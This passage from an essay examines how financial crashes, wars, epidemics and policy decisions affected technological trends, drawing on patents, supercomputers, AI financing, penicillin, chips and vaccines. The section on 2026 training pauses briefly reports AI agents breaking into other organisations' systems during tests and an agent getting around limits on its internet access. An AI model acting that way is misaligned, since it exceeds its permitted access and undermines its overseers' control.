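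Studies of patents show more damage, because they compare firms and places that the banking collapse hit to different degrees. In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, Nanda and Nicholas (2014) found that research firms based in counties with more bank distress produced fewer and lower-quality patents. The effect was strongest in industries that need a lot of capital. The national effect was much smaller than the local one, because many research firms were in counties with less bank distress or in industries that needed less capital.

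Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, used a century of patents to compare harder-hit areas with others before and after the crisis. Independent inventors then still produced a large share of American patents. Their patenting fell sharply in the harder-hit areas and stayed low for a long time, mostly because they lost access to finance. Young and inexperienced inventors lost the most, while patenting by large firms increased. The patents that disappeared were mostly of lower quality, which helps to explain how heavy local losses could coexist with Field's national figures.

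The Depression of the 1930s seems to have caused little or no lasting loss to technology as a whole. But it did cause lasting losses for independent inventors, and it sped up the shift of invention into corporate laboratories.

### Why credit matters

In theory, a recession is a good time for research. A company with few orders loses little output by moving its engineers from production to new designs, and the results may be ready when demand returns. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues tested this in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), using data on about 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. They identified firms that would have trouble borrowing from records of missed payments to suppliers.

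Firms with good access to credit devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad years, while firms with poor access devoted a smaller share. The firms with poor access also cut research spending sharply in recessions and did not raise it by as much in good years, so these swings lowered their average spending. A crash in which credit becomes scarce should therefore do more harm than an ordinary recession of the same depth, and young companies should suffer more than large ones, as happened in the 1930s.

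Slumps also slow the spread of existing inventions. Installing a new technology takes money and management time, and the return is smaller when sales are weak. In *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) included this effect in a model of the American economy and concluded that weak demand caused a significant part of the productivity slowdown after the 2008 crisis, largely by slowing adoption. The size of the effect depends on their model, so it is less direct evidence than a comparison of firms. If they are right, a laboratory's progress can return to trend before the rest of the economy does.

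### Did the 2008 crisis slow supercomputers?

The growth rate of the TOP500 supercomputers fell at about the time of the 2008 financial crash and has never recovered. The Next Platform (2019) dates the first slowdown to the June 2008 list, when the slowest machine was slightly slower than expected. Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines began to slow in June 2013.

The recession does not explain the slow growth well, although some people blamed it at first because governments and companies were cutting their budgets. The first weak list came out in June 2008, three months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and buyers had ordered most of the machines on that list well before then. Slow growth also outlasted the recession, whereas a few years of tight budgets should have caused only a one-time drop below the trend, with growth then returning to its earlier rate.

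Erich Strohmaier, one of the ranking's compilers, attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which had allowed chips to run faster without using more power. He thinks two groups of buyers responded differently. Companies, which own many of the machines near the bottom of the list, watch price and performance closely. When new machines improved less than they expected, they kept the old ones or bought smaller replacements, so growth slowed first at the bottom. Government laboratories have fairly steady budgets, and they saved for an extra year or two to buy bigger machines. This hid the slowdown at the top until about 2013, when they could no longer keep delaying purchases further. Meanwhile, the average age of a system on the list rose from 7.6 months to more than 15.

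Strohmaier found that machines gained processors more slowly after 2008, while each processor kept improving at its old rate. This complicates the explanation. If it is right, the end of Dennard scaling must have affected what people bought. It could have, because many programs gain less from extra cores than from a faster clock, and power bills rise with the number of processors. But the ranking alone can't distinguish these causes from a shortage of money.

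According to Fulton, Strohmaier also said in 2020 that a global downturn in 2013 led research institutions to postpone replacements by at least two years. This is hard to accept as stated, because the world economy grew roughly 3 percent that year, although parts of Europe were in recession. The Next Platform adds that some laboratories held back their budgets until the first exaflop machines became available.

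The financial crisis may have influenced when buyers cut back, but it is a poor explanation for a slowdown that has lasted 18 years. The dot-com crash of 2000–2002 hit technology companies directly, yet TOP500 performance kept growing quickly until 2008. Chip clock speeds were still rising during that crash.

### Biotechnology after 2021

Tight credit is likely to hurt biotech companies, since most have no product to sell and pay for trials with investors' money. A widely followed fund of American biotech shares lost more than 60 percent of its value between February 2021 and May 2022, as the pandemic boom ended and interest rates rose. New share offerings nearly stopped, and many companies laid off staff and dropped all but their most advanced drugs.

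The number of new clinical trials fell too, by roughly a fifth between 2021 and 2023, according to IQVIA, a company that runs and tracks trials. Part of that fall was due to COVID-19 research winding down rather than to finance.

Approvals of new drugs have held up since, but it is too early to tell from them how much harm the slump did. Testing in people takes so long that a typical drug that should have entered trials in 2022 would not have been approved until about 2030. The loss may also be smaller than the number of missing trials suggests, if companies dropped their weakest projects first, as inventors seem to have done in the 1930s. For now, it seems most likely that the slump moved the number of trials to a lower level without changing its long-run growth rate.

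DNA sequencing kept getting cheaper during the biotech slump. Illumina made its big price cut in 2022, when biotech shares were near their low. It was an established company with the money to finish its new machine, though many of its customers were short of cash.

### How the AI boom affects supercomputers

A boom in one field can slow another that uses the same parts. The November 2026 edition of the TOP500 had only 27 new systems, the lowest number ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500's announcement (2026). The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* counted 45 a year earlier. The ten fastest machines were the same as in June. According to Tom's Hardware, the combined speed of the list rose 4.4 percent in six months, compared with about 19 percent at its usual rate of doubling every two years.

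ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's compilers see no slowdown in technology itself and link the shortfall to AI. Memory and other components have become hard to get because hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, are buying much of the supply. Five American hyperscalers owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Factories for advanced chips and memory take years to build, so in the short run a large order from a cloud company can delay a university's purchase.

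That account is plausible, but one list is weak evidence for it. The compilers also describe a mature phase in the cycle of new machines, and little change is not surprising so soon after June 2026, when a new Chinese machine took first place. Lower down the list, the speed of the 50th machine still rose 12 percent. The Next Platform also notes that the ranking covers only machines whose owners submit results, and many large ones never do. Some of the missing growth may be in AI data centres that are not on the list.

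An earlier lull is a reason for caution. In November 2020 TOP500 also reported the fewest new entries up to then, and combined speed had risen only 9 percent in six months. Over the next six years combined speed still doubled about every two years. If annual growth returns to about 40 percent in 2027, the shortage will have caused a small level shift, but several more lists like the latest one would amount to a second rate shift.

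### How companies pay for AI computing

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that AI developers often have to buy computing capacity before they know how many customers they'll have. If they buy too much, the cost reduces their margins. If they buy too little, customers run into usage limits and may leave for a competitor.

For several years the largest technology companies could pay for most of their data centres from the cash their businesses generated. But in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investment in computing infrastructure had reached 1.4 percent of US output by early 2026, twice its earlier share. A credit crisis could cut this spending more deeply if companies borrow more of the money for it.

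Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of one developer, Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme, most of it for chips.

In the chip deal, investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic defaults, the chip designer Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

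| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | yes | 1 point above US government bonds |
| A2 | $24 billion | yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | no | 8.5% |

Lenders to part B are also repaid last, so the 2.75 points of extra interest they receive over A2 reflect both risks. Broadcom's promise is therefore worth at most 2.75 points to investors.

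The owners of five data centres for the same programme have raised another $15.2 billion. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the centres on Anthropic's behalf, and Google promises to absorb part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, the debt carries 7.75 percent interest and the first lease runs for ten years, twice as long as the lease on the chips. The owners of such buildings are therefore relying on demand for AI computing to outlast at least one generation of equipment.

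Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The best evidence for this is part B, whose lenders took the risk on Anthropic and the chips without Broadcom's guarantee. Anthropic's revenue has also caught up quickly, to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. The Information, by contrast, describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts total investment by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. Its discussion drew on executives of three smaller cloud companies, which have to raise far more of their money from outside than Google or Microsoft do.

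Both views may be right, for different companies and dates. The Anthropic deals show that lenders will finance one or two gigawatts based on expected revenue. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the chip arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost roughly $700 billion at a similar price per gigawatt. Nobody has tested the market for AI debt at that scale, or in a bad year.

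The guarantees protect lenders much better against the failure of one customer than against a collapse of the whole market. Broadcom and Google can reassure lenders because they have many other sources of income, but both also earn money from the AI boom. In a general AI crash, Broadcom could lose chip orders in the same months that it had to cover Anthropic's debts.

### What a crash would do to computing growth

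Even a severe crash would probably not reduce the world's AI computing power. If a developer went bankrupt, its lenders could lease or sell its chips. The new owners would have good reason to keep most of them in use, because running a chip costs far less than buying one.

When the amount of computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for about 60 percent of everything sold so far. If a crash then halves spending, but each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, the amount sold falls by only about a quarter. The total ever sold still grows by 45 percent that year, compared with 150 percent without the crash.

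What happens afterwards matters more. In the table, performance per dollar improves at the same rate in every case, spending halves in the first year of each crash, and world output grows 3 percent a year.

| Course of spending | Type of shock | Computing power sold per year after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | none | about 9,500 |
| Flat for a second year, then old growth rate | level shift | about 1,700 |
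| Grows only as fast as world output after the first year | rate shift | about 35 |

In the level-shift case, every later milestone arrives about 1.9 years late. That delay would hurt investors badly but would hardly affect a forecast measured in decades. In the rate-shift case, growth per decade falls far below a thousandfold. The first row is itself unrealistic, because the world could not afford ten years of such growth in spending.

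After a sharp fall, spending looks very unlikely to return to its earlier trend. If it halved and then stayed flat for a year, it would have to quadruple in each of the next two years to catch up. Chip factories and power connections could not expand that fast, even if the money were available.

A combination of a level shift and a milder rate shift seems most plausible. The 68 percent annual growth in spending began in a boom, and investors who had lost money would probably not support it again soon. That growth cannot continue far into the 2030s anyway, so a crash might only bring the slowdown forward. Performance per dollar should be less affected, because the leading chip designers are large, profitable companies, and such companies kept inventing in the 1930s. Sellers would also have to cut prices, so each remaining dollar would buy more. Improvement could still slow later if weak sales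 led manufacturers to postpone new factories.

A financial crash might benefit supercomputing centres. If memory and accelerators are scarce because AI companies are buying so many, a crash would free some for laboratories that have been waiting for them.

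## Wars, epidemics and government decisions

A financial crash mostly takes money away from research, but in a war or an epidemic, governments spend far more than usual on a few urgent problems and worry much less about waste. They promise to buy a product before it exists, so companies can build factories without guessing at demand. They press rival companies to share patents and results. They pay for several approaches at once, knowing some will fail, and relax rules so production can start before testing ends.

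An emergency can speed up one field while slowing another, because the scientists, machines and materials it requires usually come from other work. Jurvetson's claim that the world wars had no meaningful impact could therefore be roughly true of technology as a whole but wrong about most individual fields.

### War research in the United States

Before 1940 the US government funded very little outside research except in agriculture. That June, President Roosevelt put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge of a new committee for military research, which a year later became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes how it worked. OSRD hired companies and universities under short contracts, and they usually started work weeks or months before signing. Its spending rose from $6.2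 million in the year to June 1941 to $167.5 million four years later, and radar received the most. For the atomic bomb, it scaled up several methods of enriching uranium before anyone knew which would work.

Some of this progress displaced progress in basic science. The chemist James Conant, who ran the weapons side of OSRD for most of the war, wrote that "further advances in pure science for the most part were suspended".

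Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied how this research affected invention after the war. They collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and matched the resulting inventions to American patents from 1920 to 1979. For each cluster, meaning one technology in one county, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then checked whether clusters with a higher share later produced more patents.

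Until 1940, patenting followed the same trend in clusters that later got a lot of OSRD research as in those that got less. During the war it jumped in the heavily funded clusters, then fell briefly when the war ended and rose for two decades. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. The gap was still widening 25 years after the war, so for these clusters the war caused a rate shift.

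Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where OSRD set up its main radar laboratory, is the most extreme case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and then rose to more than ten times that level by 1965.

The growth came mainly from firms that had never been OSRD contractors, and not from patents that cited wartime inventions. It was about as large in clusters where the government funded little research after the war. Gross and Sampat think the war created local groups of people with experience in new technologies, and that other firms moved in or started up around them.

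But the effect came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s, and mostly from electronics. Clusters with only a little OSRD research declined after the war, so some invention may have moved, and comparing clusters can't separate that from new invention.

Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, reports that American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies ran 50 to 60 percent higher for decades, relative to the least funded ones, while foreign inventors showed no similar divergence. Moves within the United States can't explain this difference between countries. American inventors turned towards electronics and communications, but the comparison doesn't show whether they invented more in total.

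### Penicillin

The Scottish physician Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. About a decade later a team at Oxford purified the active substance, penicillin, but could not make enough to test it properly. In the summer of 1941 two of the team, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, went to the United States for help making more. The official in charge of distributing the drug, quoted by Sampat, recalled that the country then had too little penicillin to treat a single patient, and that by the spring of 1942 it had enough for one.

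The difficulty was growing the mould. Researchers at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould produced far more penicillin in corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, manufacturers eventually used a strain from a mouldy cantaloupe that produced six times as much as Fleming's. They also moved from flasks to large tanks, which Time's *Penicillin Production* describes as the biggest step forward. Tanks shortened the growth cycle from six days to three and helped cut the price by nearly 85 percent.

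Companies were slow to cooperate. In October 1941 Bush asked Merck, Pfizer, Lederle and Squibb to pool their results. Only Merck was willing, and it worried that sharing would break antitrust law. At a second meeting in December, Merck promised to share if the Justice Department allowed it. The others agreed to send reports to the government, which could pass them on. Over twenty companies eventually took part, according to *Alexander Fleming*. The government also made companies license their penicillin patents to it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*. It also supported a parallel attempt to synthesize penicillin chemically, which failed.

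The army guaranteed demand for penicillin. From the spring of 1943 it bought 150 million units a week for its hospitals, according to HistoryNet. A year of purchases at that rate would have equaled more than a third of all the penicillin made in 1943. By 1944 the army was receiving 85 percent of a much larger output.

| Year | US penicillin output, billions of units | Average growth per year since the previous row |
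|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | – |
| 1944 | 1,633 | 78 times |
| 1945 | 7,052 | 4.3 times |
| 1949 | 133,229 | about 2.1 times |

HistoryNet gives the first three figures. The last comes from a Bangladesh Post article, a weaker source, which also reports that the price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to under ten cents by 1949. That 200-fold fall in six years was faster than a thousandfold per decade. Growth like this was possible because the industry started from almost nothing, and the table shows how quickly it slowed.

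The war plausibly sped up the development of penicillin by several years, though nobody can say how long it would have taken in peacetime. The discovery was already 13 years old when Florey and Heatley arrived in the United States, and no British company had been able to help them produce the drug. But the war also hindered the work. MIT Technology Review reports that penicillin researchers sometimes competed for equipment with the laboratories building the atomic bomb, and in Britain air raids and shortages of workers and materials slowed production.

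Most wartime medical research went less well. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat describe its results during the war as mixed but find a larger effect afterwards. According to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*, decades later research was still up about 60 percent on subjects that were new during the war and just under 20 percent on existing ones.

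### What mobilisation did to factories

Alexander Field, who argued that productivity grew quickly during the Depression, thinks the war interrupted that progress. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell 1.40 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, after rising 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941.

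At the 1930s rate, productivity would have risen about 24 percent over seven years. Instead, it fell about 9 percent, leaving it roughly 27 percent below its earlier path, a gap equal to ten years of progress at that rate. This assumes, as Field does, that the fast growth of the 1930s would have continued without the war.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, gives a steeper fall for the war years alone, 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. He trusts that figure less because the government controlled prices and bought most of the new products.

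Factories had to switch suddenly to goods they had never made, and a few years later they switched back. Materials ran short, and companies hoarded them. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, Japan had cut off almost all American supplies of natural rubber by April 1942, and the United States had practically none of its own.

Workers learned to build weapons more cheaply, but Field argues that most of what they learned applied only to those weapons. B-24 bombers became cheaper as factories built more of them, and so did their successors, the B-29s. But on average a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. Whether bomber factories became more productive depends on how many B-24s one B-29 was worth, and we can't judge that from market prices because the government was the only buyer.

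Ethan Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, used records of individual production lines in aircraft plants to study what happened when the military's needs shifted from one type of aircraft to another. Larger orders raised productivity, mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. Managers there improved their methods, sent work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. In slides with the same title, Ilzetzki (2021) gave a preliminary estimate of 0.2 percent more productivity for each 1 percent rise in demand. These gains are consistent with Field, since each production line can improve while manufacturing as a whole loses more from changeovers and shortages.

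Critics have objected that 1941 was hardly a peacetime year. Field replies that by December 1941 the United States had spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defence from 1940 to 1945.

His treatment of capital is more open to question. He counts government-owned factories, which added about 8 percent to manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32 percent in 1948. If some of these factories were poorly suited to making peacetime goods, part of the measured decline reflects idle buildings and machines, and companies may have lost less know-how than the decline suggests. But without these factories, his formula still gives a fall of about 0.5 percent a year.

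Field may well be right about factories, and Gross and Sampat about invention. The war seems to have directed research towards electronics for decades and set back progress in making ordinary goods by some years. On this evidence, the war was neither harmless to technology, as premise three claims, nor a general accelerator of it.

### Early chips and the Moon landings

Gwern points out in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments heavily supported computing during the Cold War, because the United States saw it as an advantage over the Soviet Union. Companies had invented the integrated circuit largely with their own money, but at first almost the only buyers were the military and NASA. The biggest early uses were in the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, which needed small, light and reliable electronics almost regardless of price.

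The economist John Tilton collected the figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The last column here is the value of production divided by the average price.

| Year | Average price per chip | Military share of production | Chips produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% | about 80,000 |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% | about 9.5 million |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% | about 134 million |

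The price of chips fell 21-fold in six years. Government orders let manufacturers produce enough chips to learn how to make them cheaply, and lower prices brought in commercial buyers. By 1968 these buyers took most of the output, so growth could continue even as the military's share shrank. Government orders very probably brought commercial demand forward, though we can't tell by how much.

Spaceflight had no such second market. The first Moon landing came in 1969, 12 years after the first satellite. NASA's budget had peaked in 1966 at over 4 percent of federal spending, and by the mid-1970s it had fallen by about two thirds after inflation. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and NASA launched its last Saturn V, the rocket that took crews there, the following year. Anyone who had extended the progress of 1957 to 1969 would have expected bases on the Moon by the 1980s.

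The same programme therefore helped start one lasting trend and produced another that ended as soon as the government stopped paying. This matters for computing now because AI companies can keep spending only if they find customers for what their chips produce.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent example of an emergency speeding up medical development. The timeline for Moderna's vaccine starts on the day researchers in China released the virus's genetic sequence.

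| Date in 2020 | Stage | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Release of the sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design | 2 |
| 7 February | First batch for human tests | 27 |
| 16 March | First volunteer in Phase I | 65 |
| 27 July | Start of Phase III, with about 30,000 people | 198 |
| 16 November | First results on effectiveness | 310 |
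| 18 December | US emergency authorisation | 342 |

Clinical development normally takes about eight years, but for this vaccine it took nine months. Scientists could design the vaccine in two days because much of the work was already done. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to stop the immune system from reacting too strongly to synthetic messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells. Other researchers had developed the fat particles that deliver it. Government scientists had worked out how to hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus in the right shape.

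After that, developers saved time mostly by overlapping steps. Animal studies continued during Phase I, and Phase II started before Phase I had finished. During Phase III, manufacturers made doses that they would have had to throw away if the vaccine had failed. The US government carried much of this risk. It paid for Moderna's trials and agreed in August 2020 to buy 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a similar vaccine, payable only if the vaccine succeeded.

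The epidemic shortened the last stage. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers fall ill, and the virus was spreading so quickly that Moderna recorded 196 cases within a few months, 185 of them in the placebo group. A trial of a less effective vaccine, or of a vaccine for a rarer disease, would have taken much longer. Regulators also accepted about two months of safety data for emergency use, and Moderna did not receive full approval until January 2022.

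The pandemic disrupted other medical research. Hospitals closed trials to new patients, and in March 2020 the trial software company Medidata reported that the number of patients joining trials per site was down about 65 percent from a year earlier. Many trials restarted within months, so most of them were only delayed.

Chip production did not shrink during the pandemic, despite the well-known chip shortage. Worldwide chip sales rose from $412 billion in 2019 to $556 billion in 2021, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Carmakers had cancelled orders in the spring of 2020, and chipmakers used the capacity to make chips for laptops and other electronics. When demand for cars recovered, carmakers had to wait for chips. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners expected them to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year as a result.

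Some gains from the vaccine effort have lasted. Companies now have messenger RNA factories and experience in using them, and developers are testing the method against cancer. But political support has weakened. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

### Taiwan's factories and the helium shortage of 2026

Gwern argues that the long record of faster computers is weak evidence of how well chipmaking would survive a large war. No major war reached the main chipmaking countries during the six decades he considers.

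Chipmaking has also become much more concentrated. Gwern cites a count in which 20 manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometre features, the leading technology of about 2001, but only five could make 20- to 22-nanometre chips a decade later. Rising costs explain much of this. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and in 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC estimated that one would cost $20 billion. TSMC now makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, though it has started production in Arizona.

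A war over Taiwan could stop most of the supply of new chips for years, though existing chips elsewhere would keep running. If rebuilding took five years and growth then resumed at its old rate, computing power would stay about five years behind its earlier trend. But losing TSMC's experienced engineers and supplier relationships could slow improvement for much longer, and a country rebuilding after a war might have other priorities. Some of Gwern's figures are old, but the concentration he describes has only increased.

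The war between the United States and Iran has tested a smaller weakness in chip production, its dependence on helium. In March 2026 Iranian strikes knocked out the Ras Laffan gas complex in Qatar, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. Qatar makes about 30 percent of the world's helium as a by-product of liquefied natural gas, according to Tom's Hardware's *The ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage*. Chip factories use helium to control temperature and find leaks, and they have few substitutes for it.

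Taiwan was unusually exposed because it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). In April, analysts warned of delays, particularly in memory chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about two thirds of the world's memory in a few large factories (quoted in IT-Online, *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks*, 2026).

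China restricted its helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. Asian buyers turned to American helium, according to Yu (2026) in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*. Helium was still in short supply worldwide in mid-October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026).

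So far there is no clear sign that this has reduced the supply of AI chips, and Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips jumped in the third quarter of 2026. Chipmakers may have paid more for helium or kept it for their most profitable products. The burden would then fall on cheaper chips and on other helium users, such as hospitals with MRI scanners. Memory has been scarce this year, but heavy buying by AI companies would explain that even without a war.

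### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the rules, and the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, but allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the stronger H200. These frequent changes make it hard to measure the effect of any one rule.

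Crosignani and colleagues (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in combined market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' profits and employment fell afterwards, as did bank lending to them.

The effect on Chinese AI is less certain. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China had 15 percent. But it also found that leading Chinese models had trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's reduced-speed chips, using them unusually efficiently. China also built LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500, without accelerators.

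The controls have probably made Chinese developers work harder on efficiency and domestic chips, and left them with less computing power than they wanted. Nobody can observe how far they would have got without the controls. The controls have probably had little effect on the world's total computing power, because AI chips have been scarce and other customers bought the ones China could not.

### Cuts to American biomedical research

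A government can also slow a field by withdrawing funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. In June 2025 some of its staff protested in an open letter, the Bethesda Declaration, that the agency had ended about 2,100 grants worth $9.5 billion since January. Patel and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, counted 383 clinical trials with over 74,000 participants that had lost NIH funding by mid-August. Courts later restored some grants. Congress refused the administration's request to cut the agency's 2026 budget by about 40 percent and kept it roughly level.

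Drug development is so slow that the damage will be hard to see in approvals for a long time. In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues identified past grants that a 40 percent cut would probably have eliminated. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved since 2000 had patents that cited research from such grants. A citation doesn't prove that a drug depended on the research, and other funders might have paid for some of it. But the wartime contracts suggest that the effects of a change in funding can last for decades, and there is no obvious reason why this would be true only of increases.

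### The AI training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

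OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. This broader pause covered training, testing and use with software tools for the company's most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had started to reach customers on 3 September.

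Training compute for the largest models doubles about every five months, so a two-week pause amounts to about a tenth of a doubling, and companies could keep receiving chips during it. The September pause could matter more, since OpenAI gave no end date. But competitors can overtake a company that pauses alone, which gives it a reason to restart. A lasting change in the growth rate would probably require rules that bind all the leading developers, and so far the pauses have been voluntary.

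### Which effects lasted

The gains that lasted longest are those that found other users once the emergency ended, as electronics, penicillin and chips did.

| Event | Sped up | Slowed | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US war research, 1940–1945 | Radar, electronics, atomic energy | Basic science | Yes, and the gap in patents was still widening in 1970 |
| Penicillin programme | Antibiotics | Other users of scarce equipment, to some extent | Yes |
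| US war production | Output of particular weapons | Productivity in manufacturing as a whole | The loss was still visible in 1948, and most weapon-making skills lost their use |
| Military and NASA chip purchases | Integrated circuits | No clear case | Yes, because commercial buyers took over |
| Apollo programme | Large rockets and crewed flight | No clear case | No, Moon landings ended in 1972 |
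| COVID-19 | Messenger RNA vaccines | Other clinical trials, car production | Partly for vaccines, while most trials recovered |
| Chip export controls since 2022 | Chinese work on efficiency and domestic chips | Chinese access to computing power | Still in force in changing forms |
| NIH grant cuts since 2025 | No clear case | Biomedical research | Too early to tell |
| Helium shortage of 2026 | American helium sales | Possibly cheaper chips | Shortage continuing in October, no visible drop in AI chips |
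| AI training pauses of 2026 | Work on safeguards | Training and release of the newest models | August pauses lasted weeks, September pause had no end date |

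## How far a technological trend can be extended

To judge whether a shock slowed a technology, or when a curve will reach some milestone, we need an estimate of where the technology was otherwise heading. Forecasters mostly get it from one of two rules. Moore's law in its general form is that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law, after a 1936 study of aircraft costs by the engineer Theodore Wright, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. In symbols:

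Moore: cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(−*gt*)

Wright: cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

Here *g* is the yearly rate of decline and *w* measures how strongly cost responds to production. For solar panels, *w* is about 0.38, so each doubling of production cuts the price by 23 percent.

### When the two rules agree

If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *r*, Wright's formula implies that cost falls at the yearly rate *wr*, which is Moore's law with *g* = *wr*. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the relation fits real data closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that cumulative production of transistors grew at a rate of 0.582 (about 79 percent a year) and that *w* was 0.849. The product of these is 0.494, and the measured rate of decline in cost was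 0.498 (39 percent a year).

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If it halves, to a rate of 0.291, Moore's law still gives a nearly 150-fold fall in transistor prices over ten years, but Wright's law gives only about a 12-fold fall. The earlier estimates of how an AI crash would affect computing growth followed Moore's law, because they assumed that chips would keep improving at the same rate while spending collapsed. Under Wright's law, a collapse in orders would also slow chip improvement, so the crash would do more lasting damage.

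Spaceflight offers a real case. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, studied how long spacecraft last. For craft sent to explore other worlds, the two rules fitted past lifespans almost equally well. For satellites, the number reaching the end of their lives each year rose quickly and then levelled off. With level numbers, the Wright curve for satellites adds roughly the same amount of lifespan every year, whereas the Moore curve adds a constant percentage, so they point to very different futures. (The satellite data leave out everything still in orbit, which could bias both curves.)

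Whether Wright's law describes a cause matters for policy, because if it does, a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. But causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation well established but the causal link unproven. They also cite research by Magee and others that found exponential improvement in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

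### Testing the rules on old data

A curve that fits the past well may still forecast badly. Hindcasting is a better test. A researcher fits the curve using only the data available by some past year, then compares its forecasts with what happened later.

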